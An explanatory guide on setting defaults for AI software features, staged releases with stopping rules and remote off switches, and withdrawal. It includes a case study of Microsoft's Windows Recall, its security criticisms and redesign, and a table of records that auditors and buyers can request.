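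## How to choose a default, release in stages and withdraw a feature

Sales and complaints give little warning of mistakes that are rare or hard to notice, so a software maker has to make most of its safety decisions before it switches a feature on. The four questions in the table can help it choose a default. They work best when applied to one activity at a time, because showing output, reading data, training models and taking actions may each need a different default.

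| Question | Favors on | Favors active choice | Favors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the feature read and do? | It works only on text the user gives it | It reads other material in the background | It acts for the user or trains on their data |
| How bad is its worst plausible failure? | Minor, or easy to undo | Serious, but the user can put it right | Serious and permanent |
| Can users notice errors? | At once | Only by checking the original | Hardly ever |
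| What would most informed users choose? | Nearly all would say yes | They are divided | Most would say no |

The maker should normally follow the most cautious answer. Even if 95% of users would welcome an assistant that could leak their whole mailbox, their approval wouldn't make a leak easier to undo. But the maker needs a limit on which failures count as plausible, since anyone can imagine a bad summary that leads to a death. One workable limit is to count only failures that have happened in a similar product or that a tester can produce. The maker should also consider what people would have without the feature, because ordinary search results mislead people too.

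| Feature | What decides | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Button that rewrites selected text | The user picks the text, sees the result and can undo it | On |
| Summaries of incoming email | Readers can find a missing deadline only by opening the email | Active choice |
| AI answers to general searches | Users are divided, as Verasight's survey found | Active choice |
| AI answers to health searches | Wrong advice can do permanent harm | Off, until a test shows that they mislead fewer people than ordinary results |
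| Agent that sends replies | Nobody can take back a promise once a customer has read it | Off |
| Tool that records the screen | A thief could copy the whole record | Off |

A maker that dislikes the result can change the feature. For example, it can have an agent draft a reply and wait for the user to press Send, rather than act alone. Microsoft does something similar in Windows, where Copilot can look at a user's files and recent activity only if the user agrees, according to *Microsoft's AI Laptop Chip Is Finally Getting Something To Do* (Anderson, 2026).

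Benefiting most users is not enough to justify switching a feature on by default. Suppose that, among people who never change a default, 80% would gain $5 a year from a feature and 20% would lose $30. Switching it on would leave them worse off by an average of $2 a year. To find out what informed users want, a maker can let a random sample try the feature and then require them to choose whether to keep it on.

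Active choice also has a drawback, because each question interrupts the user. Someone who has to answer five questions before opening a letter will probably click through them without thinking. It is better to ask when the feature first becomes relevant, such as when a long email arrives.

### The case for starting switched on

Email services generally don't ask permission before a spam filter reads a user's mail, and few people would want them to, although the first row of the table says they should. Without a filter, inboxes would fill with junk and fraud, and the people most at risk would often be those least likely to look for the setting. The filter makes mistakes, but it moves suspect messages to a folder where the user can still find them.

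The case for turning on security updates by default is even stronger, because an unprotected computer can infect others. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack spread between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many victims had not installed the fix. People tend to put off updates because they don't notice the benefit when nothing goes wrong.

Accessibility aids raise a different problem because someone may need the aid to find its switch. A blind person, for example, can't easily search a settings menu for a screen reader. Windows and the iPhone leave their screen readers off by default but let people start them with a shortcut during setup. This example supports making help available from the first screen more than it supports switching everything on.

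Generative AI shares some of these advantages. Someone who finds writing difficult may never look for a tool that could help, and the search-engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed that people sometimes come to like what they would not have chosen. Some AI features also do the same job as the older tools. A language model that only flags fraudulent invoices is a kind of spam filter and should probably be on by default.

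Turning on a writing assistant or summary tool by default is harder to defend than doing so for security updates or spam filters. Leaving these tools off doesn't put other people at risk the way skipping a security update can. Users also disagree about whether they want them, while hardly anyone wants spam. People may read a summary instead of the original message. A hostile email may also cause an assistant to leak private files, which is more serious than a spam filter letting the email into the inbox.

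Even software that should be on by default can fail. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it within 80 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't receive the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The failure was a reason to send updates to a few computers first, which CrowdStrike then promised to do, rather than a reason to leave security software off by default.

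### Release in stages

In a staged release, a maker gives a feature to a small group, checks the results and then moves to a larger one. It might start with its own staff, then add volunteers, then 1%, 10% and finally all of its users. Microsoft releases new versions of Windows this way. Version 26H2 came out on September 29, 2026, and 51 days later *Windows 11 Version 26H2 Availability Expands to All Eligible PCs* (Giret, 2026) reported that Microsoft was offering it to every PC that could run it.

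Volunteers don't represent the people a default will reach, so at least one stage should draw ordinary users at random. If the feature needs an active choice, the maker can randomly select whom to ask. It should then compare everyone it asked, including those who said no, with everyone it didn't ask. Comparing those who accepted with those who refused would mix the effect of the feature with existing differences between the two groups.

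This comparison can reveal harm that no user connects with the AI. Suppose that 1% of people miss a bill in a given month, and that email summaries raise the figure to 1.1%. With a million people in each group, 11,000 people with summaries would miss a bill, compared with 10,000 without. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of only about 140, so a difference of 1,000 would alert the maker to the problem.

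A comparison group is much less useful for detecting rare failures. If summaries caused only 30 missed bills per million people, the increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. For those failures, the maker has to rely on targeted tests and reports.

A staged release also needs rules for when to stop, written before it begins, because a team that has spent a year on a feature has a strong incentive to explain away the first bad result. Suppose the maker will accept one serious failure in a million uses, the feature runs a million times a day, and users report 1% of failures. An acceptable feature would then produce an average of 0.3 reports in 30 days, while one that failed ten times as often would produce three.

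| Rule for a 30-day stage | Chance of stopping an acceptable feature | Chance of stopping one that fails ten times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one report | 26% | 95% |
| Stop after two reports | 4% | 80% |

Stopping the release after one report makes sense if the failure could cost someone their savings, because a false alarm only delays the release. For a less serious failure, the maker might wait for a second report. The rule should also name a person who can stop the release without the product team's permission.

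### Waiting for one report

If people report 1% of failures, the chance that *k* failures produce no report is 0.99ᵏ, or about 5% when *k* is 300. It therefore takes about 300 failures to have a 95% chance of at least one report, however many people use the feature. The table shows how this applies to a feature that fails once in a million uses.

| | Small release | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a day | 1 million | 100 million |
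| Failures a day | 1 | 100 |
| Time until 300 failures | 300 days | 3 days |
| Further failures if the fix takes ten days | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | 310 | 1,300 |

The small release avoids 990 failures only if the maker waits ten months before expanding it, and few would wait that long. *Microsoft Releases November Preview Updates for Windows 11* (Giret, 2026) reports that a new version of Windows Search moved into an optional update after a couple of weeks of testing with volunteers. If a feature ran a million times a day for two weeks, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 14 times, with an 87% chance that nobody reported it.

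Releasing in small stages protects much better against common failures. Suppose a bad update fails once in 1,000 uses and the maker needs a day to react. A small release used 1 million times that day would cause 1,000 failures, while a full release used 100 million times would cause 100,000.

For rare failures, being able to turn a feature off remotely can prevent more failures than a small release. If the maker could switch off a fully released feature within an hour of the report, only about four more failures would occur, instead of 1,000. Easier reporting also helps. If people reported 10% of failures, 29 failures would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one report. But a report button can't help with mistakes that users never notice.

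A remote off switch works best when the AI runs on the maker's servers. If the AI runs on a laptop, the laptop has to be online and working to receive the instruction, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. The maker should rehearse the shutdown before release and check that ordinary functions still work afterwards. The maker should also be able to turn off one part of a feature, as Apple did when it suspended summaries for news apps but kept them for others.

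Withdrawing a feature may take more than turning it off, which doesn't recall emails it has sent or erase data it has saved. The maker has to tell people which outputs may be wrong and what to check. People who depend on the feature, such as those who use AI captions at work, also need notice and an alternative unless the danger is immediate.

### Windows Recall

Microsoft changed the default for Windows Recall before customers were harmed, but much remained unresolved afterwards. On May 20, 2024, Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* announced a new class of computers with chips for running AI. Recall was one of their main features. It would regularly take snapshots of the screen and let the owner search them, for example to find a chart without remembering its file name. The snapshots would stay on the computer. A preview was due on June 18, when the computers went on sale.

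The announcement did not mention the default, but Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft backtracks on new Recall feature* reports that early testers quickly found Recall switched on. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Tsai's *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall*, then found that it stored the text from every snapshot in an unencrypted database, which a program could read without administrator rights. When Beaumont tried ordinary data-stealing software on Recall, Microsoft's own security product detected the software, but its automatic response came too late (Willison, 2024, *1st June 2024*). Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the data.

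Recall recorded nearly everything its owner looked at, including other people's messages, which by itself would have been a reason to ask users to choose whether to turn it on. It did not act for the user, and Microsoft said it did not train AI on the snapshots. But a thief could copy months of that record at once, and the owner would probably not notice. The severity of that failure and the difficulty of noticing it would both have been reasons to leave Recall off by default. The researchers found the problem by examining the software. A small release that relied on user reports might never have revealed it, because a copied file leaves the user with nothing to report.

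Microsoft changed its plan on June 7, 18 days after the announcement. *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) said Recall would stay off unless people turned it on during setup. They would also have to enroll in Windows Hello, which recognizes a face or fingerprint, and Recall would decrypt snapshots only after they signed in. An employer's administrator could stop employees from saving snapshots but could not turn saving on for them. On June 13, five days before the launch, Microsoft removed Recall from the launch and said volunteers in its Windows Insider testing program would get it first. The new computers therefore went on sale without the version researchers had criticized.

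The test was supposed to start within weeks. Microsoft later moved it to October, Neowin reported, and it began on November 22. Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) shows that computers with AMD and Intel chips joined two weeks later.

In the meantime, Microsoft had redesigned the feature. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explains that Recall now encrypts the snapshots and processes them in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even an administrator can't read. A filter is designed to keep passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers out of the snapshots. The filter is on by default and recording is off, which is a good example of choosing a separate default for each activity. Users can also remove Recall from Windows entirely.

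Recall reached the public in April 2025, about ten months late. A year later, Hagenah found a way around the new protection, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Hagenah considers the encryption and the enclave sound. But after the user signs in, Recall has to pass the decrypted snapshots to a display program outside the enclave. Malicious software running in the user's account can insert code into that program and collect the snapshots.

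Hagenah reported this on March 6, 2026. Microsoft closed the case on April 3, saying that the behavior fell within Recall's documented security design. Microsoft is partly right, because malicious software in a user's account can already read many of that user's files. But Recall adds a searchable record of things the user never chose to save. Microsoft had also said that Recall's design restricts malware from using a user's sign-in to gain access, and Hagenah's tool does roughly that. The dispute is a good reason to keep Recall off by default, since people who never turn it on have no snapshots to steal.

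Recall remained part of Windows 11 in late 2026, but its future is uncertain. Microsoft removes it by default from computers that a business manages, and employees can't use it unless an administrator allows it. According to Microsoft's documentation for administrators, if an administrator later disallows it, Windows deletes the software and any saved snapshots. This withdraws the feature more completely than hiding a button would, but it also destroys records that an employee may have wanted.

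Early in 2026, unnamed sources told Windows Central that Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form (*You won*). By September, Microsoft and PC makers were dropping the Copilot+ brand that Recall had launched with (Giret, 2026, *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand*).

Microsoft is also testing a possible successor to Recall, an unannounced app currently called Context Vault. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* says that people would have to install the app from the Microsoft Store and add material to it themselves. This would give users far more control over what it keeps. But Frischholz, in *Ohne Datenschutz-Desaster?*, notes that the app has so far used AI models in the cloud, whereas Recall works on the computer, and that the app can give other companies' AI access to the saved material. Nothing is known yet about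 how it protects that material.

Other companies may not have learned from Recall's first version. *ChatGPT macht auf Windows Recall* (WinFuture, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's new tool for recording activity on a Mac stored its data unencrypted.

### Records for auditors and buyers

Microsoft named three reviews of the redesigned Recall: months of testing by an internal security team, a test by an outside company, and an assessment of the feature's wider risks. A buyer should ask for the results and especially ask what each review left out. Microsoft described the program that displays snapshots as untrusted and outside the enclave. A buyer who asked whether the testers had attacked that program could have learned about the weakness before Hagenah published it.

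The same approach works for other AI features. An auditor or business buyer should ask for the following records and the date the maker created each one.

| Record | What to check |
|---|---|
| List of what the feature reads, stores, sends and trains on | Whether each activity has its own setting, and which other companies receive data |
| Reason for the default | Whether the maker considered the worst failure and asked informed users, or cited only expected usage |
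| Number of runs and estimated failure rate | Whether both use the same unit, and whether the tests resemble the buyer's own documents |
| Results from the comparison group | Whether the maker chose the groups at random and measured errors as well as satisfaction |
| Stopping rules | Whether they predate the release, and whether anyone overrode them |
| Opt-outs after each update | Whether the numbers rose, and how the maker explained it |
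| Incident log | When each failure began, when the first report arrived and when the failure stopped |
| Off-switch and shutdown tests | Whether any requests still reached the model, and how long a full shutdown took |
| History of defaults | Whether an update ever changed a setting that customers had left alone |

The incident log deserves particular attention because a maker that measures its response time only from the first report can claim a quick response to a failure that had gone unnoticed for months. An empty log does not prove that a feature is safe, because the maker may have no way of detecting failures. The auditor can test this by planting a few known errors during a trial and checking whether they appear in the log.

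A hospital or government department may be able to demand all of these records, but a firm with 20 employees probably can't, and some makers will refuse to share security reports with anyone. A small buyer could start with the history of defaults and the list of what the feature reads, which reveal no trade secrets. If the maker won't provide even those, the buyer can ask for a contract term that keeps new AI features off until the buyer's administrator turns them on.
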